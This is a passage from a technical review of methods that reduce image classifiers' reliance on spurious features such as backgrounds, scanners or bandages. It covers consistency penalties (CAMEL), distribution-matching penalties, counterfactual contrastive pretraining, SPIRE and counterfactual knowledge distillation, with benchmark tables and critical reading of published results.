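Even with both terms, the constant network can have the lowest total loss of the networks compared so far if $\lambda$ is large. The network in the worked example has a classification loss of 0.05 on the original gull and a penalty of 0.104, while the constant network has a classification loss of 0.69 and no penalty. The constant network therefore has the lower total once $\lambda$ exceeds about 6, and Goel and colleagues used a $\lambda$ of 100 on Waterbirds. A network that relied only on the bird and gave all three versions a probability of 0.95 would have a lower total than either at any positive $\lambda$, so a strong penalty works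 only if training can find such a network. On ISIC, Goel and colleagues raised $\lambda$ gradually from zero, which gives the network time to learn something about lesions before the penalty becomes strong.

They also varied $\lambda$ on Waterbirds with different kinds of image pairs. "Generic edits" are rotations, colour changes, cut-out patches and similar alterations that don't target the background. An "unedited pair" is two real images of the same class on different backgrounds.

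| Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds (%) | λ = 20 | λ = 50 | λ = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited pairs | 74.2 | 71.9 | 74.2 |
| Generic edits | 87.5 | 88.5 | 79.2 |
| CycleGAN edits | 82.0 | 83.3 | 89.1 |
| CycleGAN and generic edits | 89.1 | 90.6 | 53.5 |

The strongest penalty clearly helped only when the CycleGAN edits were used alone. Goel and colleagues expected this, because generic edits such as colour shifts can damage the features that identify a bird, and a strong penalty then teaches the network to ignore those features. Unedited pairs did poorly at every setting. They show different birds, so the penalty also discourages the network from responding to differences between an albatross and a duck.

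However, the best result with generic edits is within a point of the best with CycleGAN edits, so some of CAMEL's benefit on Waterbirds may come from less overfitting in general rather than from invariance to the background. Consistent with this, Goel and colleagues found that adding their penalty greatly narrowed the gap between training and validation loss on landbirds on water, one of the two minority subgroups.

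### What a low penalty guarantees

In Theorem 1, Goel and colleagues connect the penalty to mutual information for coupled sets of real images, such as the same gull on water and on land. If one image is chosen at random from a coupled set, and a class is drawn at random according to the network's predicted probabilities for that image, the mutual information is the amount, in nats, that the class reveals about the image's subgroup.

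If the probabilities for a gull on water and on land are 0.9 and 0.6, drawing "waterbird" makes it 60 percent likely that the chosen image was the one on water. Drawing "landbird" makes it 80 percent likely that it was the one on land. On average, the drawn class reveals 0.063 nats, out of a maximum of $\ln 2$, or 0.693. This equals the self-consistency loss in the worked example, and the theorem states the general result:

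$$I(\hat{Y}; Z \mid [X]) = \mathbb{E}\,\big[\mathrm{JS}\big(f(x_1), \dots, f(x_k)\big)\big]$$

Here $\hat{Y}$ is the drawn class, $Z$ is the subgroup, and $[X]$ is the coupled set with images $x_1$ to $x_k$. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the average KL divergence of several distributions from their mean. This divergence has the same formula as self-consistency, but the theorem applies it to real images.

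Since a developer has only edited images, the second half of the theorem bounds the difference. The square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence obeys the triangle inequality, so going from one point to another by way of a third is never shorter than going directly. With two subgroups, the route runs from the real water image to its edited version, then to the edited land image, and finally to the real land image. This gives

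$$I(\hat{Y}; Z \mid [X]) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\sqrt{\mathcal{L}_s} + \sqrt{e_1} + \sqrt{e_2}\big)^2\Big]$$

where $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the generator's errors in the two subgroups. If both errors and the self-consistency loss are zero, the network's predictions reveal nothing about the subgroup within a coupled set.

The bound loosens quickly as the errors grow. With a self-consistency loss of 0.063 and errors of 0.01 each, the bound is 0.20 nats, about three times its value with a perfect generator. With errors of 0.1 each, it is 0.78 nats, which is above the possible maximum, so the bound provides no guarantee.

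The errors in the theorem are also hard to make small. Goel and colleagues define them using an ideal discriminator that receives a real image and its edited version and classifies which is real. If the two differ by even one pixel, an unlimited discriminator could in principle tell them apart, which would make the error $\ln 2$. Their experiments used a different cycle loss for the generator, based on pixel distances. The theorem is therefore better read as a reason for the form of the penalty than as a guarantee about a particular trained network.

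### If a coupled set doesn't exist

The theorem assumes that every image has a counterpart in each other subgroup, and that all the images in a coupled set are equally probable. A photograph of a gull on a lake plausibly has a counterpart on land. The assumption may fail for an attribute such as age, because ageing can change how a disease looks on an X-ray, and no older patient's image may have exactly the same disease features. In that case, the mutual information in the theorem has no clear meaning. A low penalty would show only that the network treats the generator's outputs alike, and training to lower the penalty could remove useful evidence of disease.

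Equal probability matters because, when one version is rare, the information measure understates how much the classifier relies on the background. If the gull appeared on water 95 percent of the time, the same predictions of 0.9 and 0.6 would carry only 0.014 nats of information about the background instead of 0.063. Self-consistency gives each edited version equal weight, so it still penalises the difference in full.

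On ISIC, Goel and colleagues could edit only benign images, so neither the penalty nor the theorem directly constrains predictions for malignant lesions beside a bandage. This wouldn't matter in a linear classifier, where a bandage has the same weight whatever the lesion. But a deep network could learn to ignore bandages beside benign lesions and still respond to them beside malignant ones.

### If the edits are wrong

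An edit that changes the class does more damage. In the two-number example, mistakenly reversing the core value changes the score by $2w_1$. If a share $\delta$ of edits do this, they add $4\delta w_1^2$ to the average penalty, which shrinks the weight on the core feature.

Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, tested how bad edits affect training on a version of Waterbirds with two spurious features, the background and a watermark. Because the images were composites, Alavi could edit both features exactly and then introduce errors on purpose. A bad edit pasted in a bird of the other class but kept the original label. Training combined a classification loss on edited images with a KL consistency term. With no bad edits, worst-group accuracy was 98.2 percent. With 10 percent bad edits, it was 85.9 percent with the consistency term and 96.9 percent without it. A bad edit acts as one wrong label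 in the classification loss, but the consistency term also directly penalizes different predictions for two different kinds of bird.

With at least 20 percent bad edits, the network predicted the majority class for every image. Class imbalance may be the reason. Waterbirds made up 21 percent of the data, so among edited images that show a waterbird, the share with a correct label is proportional to $0.21(1-\delta)$ and the share with a wrong one to $0.79\delta$. Once $\delta$ exceeds 0.21, most images of waterbirds are labeled "landbird". Alavi proves that 0.21 is the limit for a linear classifier if the edits change every spurious feature and the core feature is almost perfectly reliable. If the edits changed only the background and left the watermark, the predicted limit was 3 percent. The theorem applies to training on edited images without a consistency term. Alavi worked out the correction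 for unequal classes after a version for equal classes had proved too optimistic.

Edits can also fail by changing too little. If the background stays the same, both images get the same prediction, and the penalty is near zero even for a network that relies only on backgrounds. When Alavi replaced the exact edits with ones from an automatic image editor, at most 0.3 percent damaged the object, but only 14 to 43 percent of the accepted edits changed the background. On the standard Waterbirds dataset, worst-group accuracy was 80.0 percent with these edits and 93.5 percent with exact ones. Checking only that an edit preserved the bird would miss this problem.

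*GRIT* (2025) studies the same difficulty in general terms and examines when a limited number of noisy pairs is enough for a classifier to perform well after a shift. The pairs can come from targeted edits, generic edits, several views of an object, or matched examples.

### Penalties that need no edited images

Veitch and colleagues avoid generators altogether. Their Theorem 3.2 lists statistical independences that every counterfactually invariant classifier must satisfy, and developers can check these on ordinary images with attribute labels. The relevant independence depends on how the label and the attribute came to be correlated:

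- If the label causes the image, the output must be independent of the attribute within each class.
- If the image causes the label, and the correlation comes from confounding without selection, the output must be independent of the attribute over the whole dataset.
- If the image causes the label, and the correlation is purely spurious and comes from selection without confounding, the output must again be independent of the attribute within each class.

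To turn an independence into a penalty, they use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two distributions $P$ and $Q$:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P, Q) = \mathbb{E}[s(a, a')] + \mathbb{E}[s(b, b')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[s(a, b)]$$

Here $a$ and $a'$ are random outputs from $P$, $b$ and $b'$ are random outputs from $Q$, and $s$ measures how similar two outputs are. The distance is zero if outputs from different distributions are on average as similar as outputs from the same distribution. With a suitable choice of $s$, this happens only when the distributions are identical. The marginal penalty compares the outputs for all images that have one attribute value to the outputs for all images that have the other. The conditional penalty makes this comparison separately within each class and adds the results.

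The marginal penalty can be high even for a perfect classifier. In the Waterbirds training set, 85 percent of the birds on water are waterbirds, compared with 1.6 percent of those on land, so a perfect classifier's outputs differ greatly between the two backgrounds. To remove that difference, the classifier would have to ignore much of the evidence from the birds. Its conditional penalty is zero because it gives every waterbird the same output on either background.

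The conditional penalty can be wrong when the image causes the label. Suppose viewers on two websites rate photographs as good or bad. The photographs are equally good on both sites, but one site adds a watermark and has harsher viewers. Among photographs rated good, the watermarked ones will tend to be better, because they had to satisfy harsher viewers. A classifier that used only the photograph, and not the watermark, would therefore give them higher scores. The conditional penalty would penalize this classifier, but the marginal penalty would not.

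Accurate edited pairs don't require this choice. An invariant classifier gives both images of a pair the same output, whatever caused the correlation.

### Matching distributions and matching pairs

As the coin-toss example showed, matching distributions is a weaker requirement than matching pairs. Suppose a classifier mislabels 20 percent of waterbirds on water and 20 percent on land, so its decisions within this class are independent of the background. It could mislabel the same birds on both backgrounds, giving a flip rate of zero, or entirely different birds, giving a flip rate of 40 percent. Fawkes and Evans work out this range for any error rate and show that the classifier is invariant only when the flip rate is zero. The range narrows as the classifier improves, so a developer learns more from matching distributions when the classifier is accurate.

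Another approach without edits is adversarial training, in which a second network is trained to predict the attribute from the classifier's internal features, and the classifier learns features that make this difficult. Goel and colleagues prove that this minimises a lower bound on the information the features carry about the attribute within each class. The bound can fall because the second network is a poor predictor, even if the information remains. They tested this on handwritten digits, with odd and even numbers as the classes and a zigzag line as the attribute. The estimated information in the features was 0.67 nats after ERM, 0.69 after adversarial training, 0.33 after Group DRO and 0.02 after CAMEL. The maximum is 0.693, so adversarial training had removed essentially none of it.

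Penalties on distributions avoid errors introduced by a generator, but they work poorly for small subgroups. A random batch of 16 Waterbirds training images contains, on average, 0.19 waterbirds on land, so most batches have none to compare with the waterbirds on water. A developer would have to use larger batches or sample the rare subgroup more often.

Later methods replace MMD with other measures of dependence. *Efficient Conditionally Invariant Representation Learning* (2022) introduces one called CIRCE and compares it with HSCIC, an earlier measure that other researchers had used to train for counterfactual invariance. HSCIC needs three times as many regressions as CIRCE, and two of them have to be repeated for every small batch. CIRCE takes less computation, but a conditional penalty still has nothing to compare within ISIC's malignant class because the necessary images are missing.

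## What consistency training has achieved

In 2020 Goel and colleagues compared CAMEL with ERM and Group DRO on four datasets. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet for three of them, and trained a small convolutional network from random weights for the fourth, a set of handwritten digits. They chose each method's settings by worst-group accuracy on validation images, then averaged the results of three runs. They left out the usual random flips and crops to isolate the effect of their method.

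In the even-or-odd digit task, most even digits are clean and most odd digits have a zigzag drawn across them. Each majority subgroup has 9,900 training images, and each minority subgroup has 100. The table shows worst-group accuracy, with the standard deviation over the three runs in parentheses.

| Worst-group accuracy (%) | ERM | Group DRO | CAMEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits with and without a zigzag | 71.5 (1.5) | 93.3 (1.3) | 97.8 (0.4) |
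| CelebA-Undersampled | 62.2 (6.8) | 82.2 (3.1) | 83.9 (1.3) |
| Waterbirds | 72.7 (2.4) | 83.8 (0.4) | 89.1 (0.4) |
| ISIC | 65.6 (1.2) | 65.0 (3.2) | 77.5 (0.4) |

CAMEL has the highest figure in every row, but some rows are much better evidence than others.

On the digits, CAMEL's error rate on the worst subgroup was a third of Group DRO's. ERM is a poor baseline here because its errors can't come only from relying on the zigzag. It classified only 75.2 percent of the odd digits with a zigzag correctly, although they are a majority subgroup and a classifier that used only the zigzag would get all of them right.

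CAMEL and Group DRO nearly tie on CelebA. CAMEL leads by 1.7 points, or about three photographs, since the test set has only 180 blond men. The published table also gives ERM an accuracy of 60.0 percent on blond men but a worst-group accuracy of 62.2 percent, which is impossible because worst-group accuracy can't be higher than the accuracy on any one group. This 2.2-point discrepancy is larger than CAMEL's lead. Jung and colleagues' hair-colour classifier is another reason for caution about this task, because its accuracy gap between men and women widened under a consistency penalty.

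CAMEL has a clear lead on Waterbirds, where it nearly equalised accuracy across the four subgroups, at 89.6 to 90.8 percent. Part of this came from lower accuracy on the majority subgroups, which fell from 98.9 percent under ERM to 90.8 for landbirds on land and from 95.0 to 89.6 for waterbirds on water. Average accuracy on the balanced test set still rose from 86.3 to 90.9 percent. If the subgroups are weighted by their shares of the training set, however, CAMEL's average is 90.5 percent and ERM's is 96.8, so a developer who expected the same mix of birds and backgrounds as in training would lose about six points by using CAMEL.

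CAMEL's largest lead over Group DRO is on ISIC, but this result needs the most qualification. CAMEL detects more malignant lesions than ERM, whose worst subgroup they are, yet both have an AUC of 92.5 percent. CAMEL therefore seems to have moved the boundary between the classes without ranking lesions any better, and lowering ERM's threshold for calling a lesion malignant might have had much the same effect. Goel and colleagues also tried up to 16 combinations of settings for CAMEL on ISIC, compared with 3 for ERM and 6 for Group DRO. An appendix labels the same accuracies as validation results. If that is right, they were measured on the images used to choose the settings and are somewhat optimistic. For malignant lesions with a pasted bandage, the most important subgroup, the published evidence is an example with an attribution map, and no accuracy is reported.

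### Edits, penalty and worst-subgroup loss

CAMEL differs from ERM by using edited images, a penalty on inconsistent predictions, and a loss that concentrates on the worst subgroup of each class. In the previous section's experiment that varied $\lambda$ on Waterbirds, the best results with CycleGAN edits and with generic edits were only half a point apart. Goel and colleagues give no standard deviations for these runs, and half a point would be three or four birds in a subgroup of 642. The larger of the two within-class accuracy gaps is slightly stronger evidence for learned edits. It was 3.1 points with CycleGAN edits and 6.5 with generic ones.

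Training with pairs of different birds did about as well as ERM in that experiment, and much worse than Group DRO, which reached 83.8 percent without any penalty. A penalty on bad pairs apparently cancelled most of the benefit of the worst-subgroup loss. The best penalty strength also differs between tasks, so a developer can't safely reuse a value from one task on another. In the main experiments, the best $\lambda$ was 100 on Waterbirds and 5 on CelebA and the digits.

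To separate the penalty from the images, one would train on the same edited images as ordinary extra data. Goel and colleagues did this with several generators:

| Dataset and generator | ERM with edited images as extra data (%) | Full method (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, CycleGAN | 76.9 | 89.1 |
| Waterbirds, Augmented CycleGAN | 63.1 | 84.9 |
| CelebA-Undersampled, StarGAN v2 | 65.9 | 80.7 |

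The full method beats ERM by 12 to 22 points, but it also uses the worst-subgroup loss, which ERM does not. Group DRO gained 11 points over ERM on Waterbirds without any edited images, so the table doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the penalty. Measuring the penalty's effect would require a further experiment with the worst-subgroup loss and the edited images but no penalty.

The results also depend on the choice of generator. With Augmented CycleGAN, the full method beat Group DRO on Waterbirds by only one point, and with StarGAN v2 it scored 1.5 points below Group DRO on CelebA.

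### When plain training is enough

Yang, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Sample Efficiency of Data Augmentation Consistency Regularization*, compared the two uses of edited images mathematically, for linear regression. Suppose there are $N$ training examples with $d$ features each, the noise in the labels has variance $\sigma^2$, and the edits change the features in $d_{\text{aug}}$ independent directions without changing the correct label. The expected excess errors are

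$$\text{penalty:}\;\; \frac{(d - d_{\text{aug}})\,\sigma^2}{N} \qquad\qquad \text{plain extra data:}\;\; \frac{(d - d_{\text{aug}} + d')\,\sigma^2}{N}$$

where $d'$ lies between 0 and $d_{\text{aug}}$ and depends on the edits. An infinitely strong penalty rules out every direction that the edits change, so training has fewer weights to estimate. Plain training still has to estimate all of them. With 30 features, 50 examples, a noise variance of 1 and edits in 25 directions, the error is 0.1 with the penalty and somewhere between 0.1 and 0.6 without it.

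The two-number images from earlier sections show when the difference between plain training and a consistency penalty disappears. Take an image with a core value of 1 and an attribute value of 2. Plain training treats the original and edited images as ordinary examples and finds the maximum-margin weights. If the edit reverses the attribute to $-2$, these weights are $(1, 0)$, so plain training already ignores the attribute. If the edit only weakens the attribute to 1, the weights are $(0.5, 0.5)$, and the classifier still relies on it. A strong penalty gives $(1, 0)$ in both cases, because any weight on the attribute makes the two images' scores differ. Pairing should therefore help most when edits change the attribute only partly, which is common with real generators.

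Yang and colleagues also considered edits that slightly alter the correct label. The penalty then has to be finite, and in their example training with it beat plain training when $\lambda$ was well chosen (the best value was 3.2). Alavi got the opposite result on Waterbirds, but the bad edits in that experiment swapped in a bird of the other class, which is a much larger error than the theory covers.

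Wang, Huang and colleagues (2022) tested several penalties on neural networks in *Toward Learning Robust and Invariant Representations with Alignment Regularization and Data Augmentation*, using ordinary alterations instead of subgroup edits. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 photographs and altered versions of them. The table shows worst-case accuracy, the share of test photographs for which the network classifies every altered version correctly.

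| Worst-case accuracy on CIFAR-10 (%) | No altered images | Plain extra data | With squared penalty | With KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texture removed | 38.3 | 76.5 | 79.4 | 75.6 |
| Rotation | 15.3 | 49.0 | 51.1 | 46.6 |
| Contrast changed | 54.5 | 77.7 | 83.4 | 79.5 |

Most of the improvement comes from adding the altered images to the training data. Penalising the squared difference between logits added another 2 to 6 points, but it lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs by 4.3 points for texture and 3.0 points for rotation. The KL penalty did worse than adding the images without a penalty in two of the three rows. In one experiment on handwritten digits, its accuracy averaged 68.7 percent with a standard deviation of 41 points, so at least one run must have failed badly. CAMEL's penalty also uses KL divergences, though in a different arrangement.

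Wang and colleagues got substantially worse results when they applied the penalties to probabilities instead of logits. This supports Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen's choice to apply their variance penalty to logits.

### Matching features across painted backgrounds

In July 2026, Yadav and colleagues came closer to the experiment missing from the CAMEL study by using a worst-subgroup loss both with and without matching. They paint four new backgrounds around each training bird. Two prompts describe water and two describe land, so the waterbirds yield more than 2,000 new images on land, compared with 56 real ones. The researchers then paste the original bird back over each result and discard images in which a detector can no longer find the bird.

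They then train the feature extractor, or encoder, to give matching features to different versions of the same bird. This stage uses no class labels. Each batch contains $B$ birds in two versions each, and the encoder and a small extra network turn every image into a list of numbers $z$. For image $m$, whose partner is $p(m)$, the loss is

$$\ell_m = -\log \frac{\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(z_m, z_{p(m)})/\tau\big)}{\sum_{n \ne m} \exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(z_m, z_n)/\tau\big)}$$

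where $\mathrm{sim}$ is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for lists that point in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones, and $\tau$ is a constant, here 0.2. This is called a contrastive loss. It is low when an image is much more similar to its partner than to anything else in the batch.

Suppose a batch contains a gull and a sparrow, each shown once in a forest and once on a lake. An encoder that attends mostly to backgrounds might give the gull in the forest a similarity of 0.4 to the gull on the lake, 0.8 to the sparrow in the forest and 0.2 to the sparrow on the lake, for a loss of 2.17. An encoder that attends to the bird might give similarities of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.2, for a loss of 0.06. An encoder that gave every image the same features would have zero loss under an ordinary consistency penalty, but here its loss would be $\ln 3$, or about 1.10.

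The loss doesn't use class labels, so it also pushes apart images of two different gulls. The model learns the classes in the second stage, in which Yadav and colleagues discard the small extra network, add a classification layer and train for six epochs with class labels. The first two epochs give every subgroup equal weight, and the other four use Group DRO. The early layers' learning rate is a tenth of the classification layer's, to preserve what they learned in the matching stage.

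The method was tested on Waterbirds and on two datasets of natural photographs, MetaShift and NICO++. In the MetaShift training images, cats are indoors on sofas and beds, and dogs are outdoors near benches and bikes. The test images show both animals on shelves. The NICO++ task is to tell foxes from wolves in autumn scenes and dim light, neither of which appears in the training images or the prompts.

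| Worst-group accuracy (%) | ERM | Cross-variant method |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 70.8 (0.5) | 92.5 (0.3) |
| MetaShift | 61.3 (3.4) | 81.7 (2.2) |
| NICO++ | 74.9 (1.8) | 87.4 (3.8) |

The gains over ERM are large on all three benchmarks. But the lead over the best competing method in the same comparison is 0.1 points on Waterbirds, 0.1 on NICO++ and 3.4 on MetaShift. Only the MetaShift lead could be a real difference, and three runs are weak evidence for it.

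When Yadav and colleagues skipped the matching stage and trained directly on the generated images with Group DRO, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 92.5 to 89.6 percent. They take this as confirmation that generated images are not enough without matching. The drop is some evidence for that, but the network without matching also had ten fewer epochs of training on the generated images. If it kept the slow learning rates in its early layers, these would also have reduced its accuracy, since it had learned nothing in a matching stage that needed preserving. The learning rates clearly matter, because using one rate for all layers cut the full method's accuracy to 85.8 percent, a larger loss than removing the matching. The 89.6 percent is also below the 91.6 percent that the same paper lists for Group DRO without any generated images.

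### The same medical images, paired and unpaired

A fairer control would pretrain on the same edited images for as long, without pairing them with their originals. Roschewitz, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Robust image representations with counterfactual contrastive learning*, had already run this control on chest X-rays and mammograms. Their attribute was the scanner that took the image, and a causal generator redrew each image as if it came from a different scanner. They compared three kinds of pretraining, all with the contrastive loss above:

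- **SimCLR** uses only real images, and a pair consists of two random alterations of the same image, such as crops.
- **SimCLR+** adds the edited images to the training set but treats them as unrelated to their originals.
- **CF-SimCLR** has the same images as SimCLR+ but pairs each real image with an edited version of it.

The clearest result is that pairing edited mammograms with their originals during training removed some of the scanner information from the features. A simple classifier could identify the scanner from the features with 85 percent accuracy after SimCLR and 68 percent after CF-SimCLR, which uses these pairs. Adding the edited images without pairing them, as SimCLR+ does, did not lower the accuracy, which was 87 percent.

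Roschewitz and colleagues then trained classifiers on these features to detect pneumonia or grade breast density. CF-SimCLR consistently outperformed SimCLR+, which beat SimCLR on some scanners but not others. *Counterfactual contrastive learning*, a workshop version from earlier the same year, had also attributed the improvement to the pairing. The benefit was largest with few labels and for rare scanners. On a Vietnamese mammogram collection, CF-SimCLR raised AUC by 4 to 6 points over SimCLR when only 560 to 1,121 images had labels. With the full set of labels (223,000 images for the largest collection), the methods often performed about equally well.

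Some comparisons showed no benefit from pairing. When the researchers replaced SimCLR with DINO-v2, a different pretraining method, paired and unpaired images gave similar results on the Vietnamese mammograms. Results were also similar on chest X-rays when the researchers fine-tuned the whole network. This makes sense if pairing mainly improves the features the network starts with, since long training with many labels can change them anyway.

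Consistency training helped even when the edits were imperfect. Roschewitz and colleagues tried three versions of the generator, whose edited mammograms passed as coming from the intended scanner 49, 77 and 96 percent of the time. Even the weakest version gave results equal to or better than SimCLR's. Going from 77 to 96 percent raised AUC by 0.5 to 4 points on the rarest scanner but made no difference on some others. All three versions preserved the rest of the image well, so the weaker ones failed by changing too little rather than by damaging the evidence of disease.

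In another experiment, they paired images edited to change the patient's sex. With the fewest labels, AUC for women rose by 2 points on one chest X-ray collection and 5 on another. On a third, the gap between the sexes narrowed partly because results for men got slightly worse. This experiment had no unpaired control, so the gains may come partly from the extra images.

A later study from the same laboratory found very little improvement. Lafargue-Hauret, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Pixel-level Counterfactual Contrastive Learning for Medical Image Segmentation*, trained networks to outline the lungs in chest X-rays, which is hard when fluid hides part of a lung. They edited the images to change both the apparent scanner and the fluid, and trained the networks to give the same spot matching features in every version. They scored the outlines from 0 to 100 by their overlap with hand-drawn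 ones. The best version that used no outlines in pretraining scored 92.8, compared with 92.3 for an earlier method that matched spots without edited images. The standard deviations over five splits of the 70 hand-outlined images were above 2 points. A second version, which compared all the edited images at once, also scored 92.3.

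## Adding edited images as labelled training examples

A developer can also add edited images to the training set as labelled examples, without comparing each one with its original. If an edit moves a gull from a lake to a forest, the new image still shows a waterbird and can be labelled as one. With enough such images, the background no longer predicts the class, and ERM is less likely to produce a classifier that relies on it.

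The table shows two ways to balance the Waterbirds training set. One repeats minority images until each class appears equally often on both backgrounds, and the other adds a copy of every image with the background switched.

| Waterbirds | Original images | With minority images repeated | With switched copies added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 3,498 | 3,682 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3,498 (184 different) | 3,682 |
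| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1,057 (56 different) | 1,113 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 1,057 | 1,113 |

The background doesn't predict the type of bird in either balanced set, whether the balance comes from repeating images or from adding copies with switched backgrounds. But repetition adds no new birds, so a large network can still memorise the 56 waterbirds on land. With the switched copies, the network sees 1,113 different waterbirds on land.

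In the two-number example with the half-hidden bird, $(0.25, 2)$, and the minority image, $(1, -2)$, the maximum-margin weights were $(1.6, 0.3)$. Repeating the minority image any number of times does not change them. Adding a copy of the half-hidden bird with the attribute switched, $(0.25, -2)$, changes them to $(4, 0)$, so the attribute has no weight.

The choice of new backgrounds has to account for the existing imbalance. Yadav and colleagues paint four new backgrounds around each bird, two of water and two of land, but the background still matches the class in $(0.95 + 2)/5$, or 59 percent, of the enlarged Waterbirds set.

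A consistency penalty does not change the subgroup counts, but penalizes differences between the outputs for the two images in each pair. Training on labels scores each image separately, so a network could give the correct class a probability of 99 percent for the gull on the lake and 80 percent for the gull in the forest, and the loss would be low for both. The penalty can also use unlabelled photographs. Labelled training has the advantage that it can use edits that change the class, such as painting out the gull.

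### Adding and removing objects

*Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations* (Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar, 2021) uses both kinds of edit in a method called SPIRE. One example is a classifier that detects tennis rackets in COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with outlines of the objects in them. The classifier found 86.6 percent of the rackets in pictures with people and 41.2 percent in pictures without people. Hiding the people changed its prediction in 63 percent of the pictures that contained both people and rackets.

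An obvious remedy is to cover the people with grey boxes and keep the label "racket". But then every picture with a grey box contains a racket, and the network may learn to look for grey boxes. SPIRE therefore tries to balance the traces of editing as well as the objects. Suppose that 200 training images comprise 90 with a racket and a person, 90 with neither, 10 with only a racket and 10 with only a person. SPIRE adds 160 edited copies:

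- 40 images with both objects lose the person.
- 40 images with both objects lose the racket.
- 40 images with neither object gain a racket.
- 40 images with neither object gain a person.

Each of the four kinds now has 90 images. Half of the images with something removed contain a racket, as do half of those with something added, so the traces left by either edit don't predict the label. An earlier method, which removed one of the two objects at random from each image, would give 90, 110, 55 and 55 images and leave rackets correlated with people.

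SPIRE can't always achieve this. If rackets and people seldom appeared together, balancing the set would mean adding an object to make pictures with both and removing one to make pictures with neither. Every picture with an added object would then contain a racket.

On the full COCO dataset, Plumb and colleagues found 29 pairs of objects for which hiding one changed the prediction about the other at least 40 percent of the time. They measured average precision, which is high when a classifier ranks images with the object above those without it. On test data in which the two objects were independent, SPIRE raised average precision only from 46.2 to 47.3 percent. The gain was much larger, from 48.9 to 83.2 percent, when the task was to tell runways from streets and the spurious object was an aeroplane. No simple edit turns a runway into a street, so the researchers removed aeroplanes from every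 picture that had them and added them to all the others. Grey boxes remained associated with runways, so a new artefact evidently doesn't always prevent improvement.

On ISIC, SPIRE raised average precision on balanced data from 71.0 to 76.4 percent. The dataset had too few real images of malignant lesions with a patch for a reliable test, so the result depends partly on edited test images.

Chang, Adam and Goldenberg (2021), in *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation*, made two new images from each original. A "factual" image keeps the bird, replaces the background with something like random noise, and keeps the label. A "counterfactual" image keeps the background, fills in the area where the bird was, and has the label "not $y$", where $y$ is the original class. The loss on it is

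$$-\log\big(1 - P(y \mid x')\big)$$

so a network that is still 90 percent sure of seeing a waterbird on an empty lake has a loss of 2.30.

With only two classes, "not a waterbird" means "landbird", which is the wrong label for an empty lake. Adding these images still weakens the correlation between water and the waterbird label, because water then appears with both labels. The table shows the effect on Waterbirds.

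| Training images | Accuracy on usual backgrounds (%) | Accuracy on switched backgrounds (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 98.4 | 76.1 |
| Plus birds removed, gap filled with shuffled pixels | 98.1 | 71.7 |
| Plus birds removed, gap filled by a generative model | 95.2 | 85.6 |
| Plus backgrounds replaced by noise | 98.4 | 80.7 |
| Plus birds removed by the generative model and noise backgrounds | 94.8 | 89.6 |

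Shuffled pixels made the classifier worse on switched backgrounds, possibly because the network learned to recognise the scrambled patch instead of the bird's absence. The convincing fill worked much better. Chang and colleagues found no clear gain on a more natural task, recognising animals photographed by wildlife cameras in new locations. The AUC was 70.2 percent with the original images alone and 72.3 percent (standard deviation 2.1 points over three runs) with both edits combined.

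### Counterfactual knowledge distillation

SPIRE needs someone to judge which patterns are spurious, and the edits of Chang and colleagues need the object's location. Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) instead starts from a trained classifier and makes images that expose its errors. Bender, Anders and colleagues developed it in *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (2023) while studying a network that classified ovarian follicles in rats. A follicle's type depends on its layers of cells, but the network seemed to be using its size. Maps of the pixels that mattered to the network did not reveal this, but when the researchers searched for changes that would flip its decision, the follicles grew or shrank.

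The method was extended in 2025 in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*. It works as follows:

1. Take a training image and search for a small, realistic change that makes the classifier choose another class. Bender and colleagues continued the search until the classifier was 80 percent confident in the new class, because examples right at the decision boundary do little to move it.
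2. Show the original and the edited image to a teacher, which can be a person or another network. The teacher decides whether the class has really changed.
3. If it has not, add the edited image to the training set with its original label. If it has, the 2023 version adds the image with its new label, while the 2025 pseudocode leaves it out.
4. Retrain the classifier on the enlarged set.
5. Make edits of validation images in the same way, and compute the feedback accuracy, which is the share of them that the teacher accepts as real changes of class.
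6. Repeat for several rounds and keep the classifier with the highest feedback accuracy.

For a CelebA photograph of a blond woman, the search looks for an edit that changes the classifier's prediction to "not blond". If the classifier relies on sex, the search may return an image of a man whose hair is just as blond. The teacher sees that the hair hasn't changed and labels the image "blond", and it is added to the training set. Blond men are the rare subgroup, and the classifier gets this example wrong, so the example has a high loss. Once the classifier has trained on enough such examples, altering the face no longer changes the prediction, and the search has to darken the hair. In the published examples, the edits added or removed makeup before the correction and changed hair colour after it.

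The teacher needs to recognise blond hair but doesn't need to suspect that the classifier relies on sex or makeup. The search produces counterfactual explanations, and the teacher picks out those that keep the class fixed.

Feedback accuracy is useful because the validation data usually contain the same spurious correlation as the training data. However, it can fail to reveal that a classifier relies on a spurious feature. If the search turned the blond woman into a dark-haired man, the teacher would accept the edit even if the classifier had responded mainly to the face. Some generators do swap one majority subgroup for another in this way, and the 2025 version uses a generator called SCE partly to avoid such swaps.

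### What the teacher contributes

The 2025 results are given as average group accuracy, the mean of the accuracies on the four subgroups. This can be much higher than worst-group accuracy, so the figures below are not comparable with most others for CelebA. RR-ClArC, the strongest competitor on several datasets, finds a direction in the network's internal features that represents the attribute and penalises sensitivity to that direction.

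| Task and spurious feature | Original classifier (%) | DFR (%) | RR-ClArC (%) | CFKD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square, background brightness | 51.1 | 52.1 | 78.6 | 94.5 |
| Smiling, pasted copyright tag | 51.3 | 53.0 | 68.7 | 79.6 |
| Blond hair, sex | 72.7 | 77.5 | 74.5 | 79.1 |
| Cancer in tissue (Camelyon17), hospital | 55.3 | 71.9 | 81.3 | 78.7 |
| Follicle type, follicle size | 65.9 | 73.3 | 79.8 | 83.9 |

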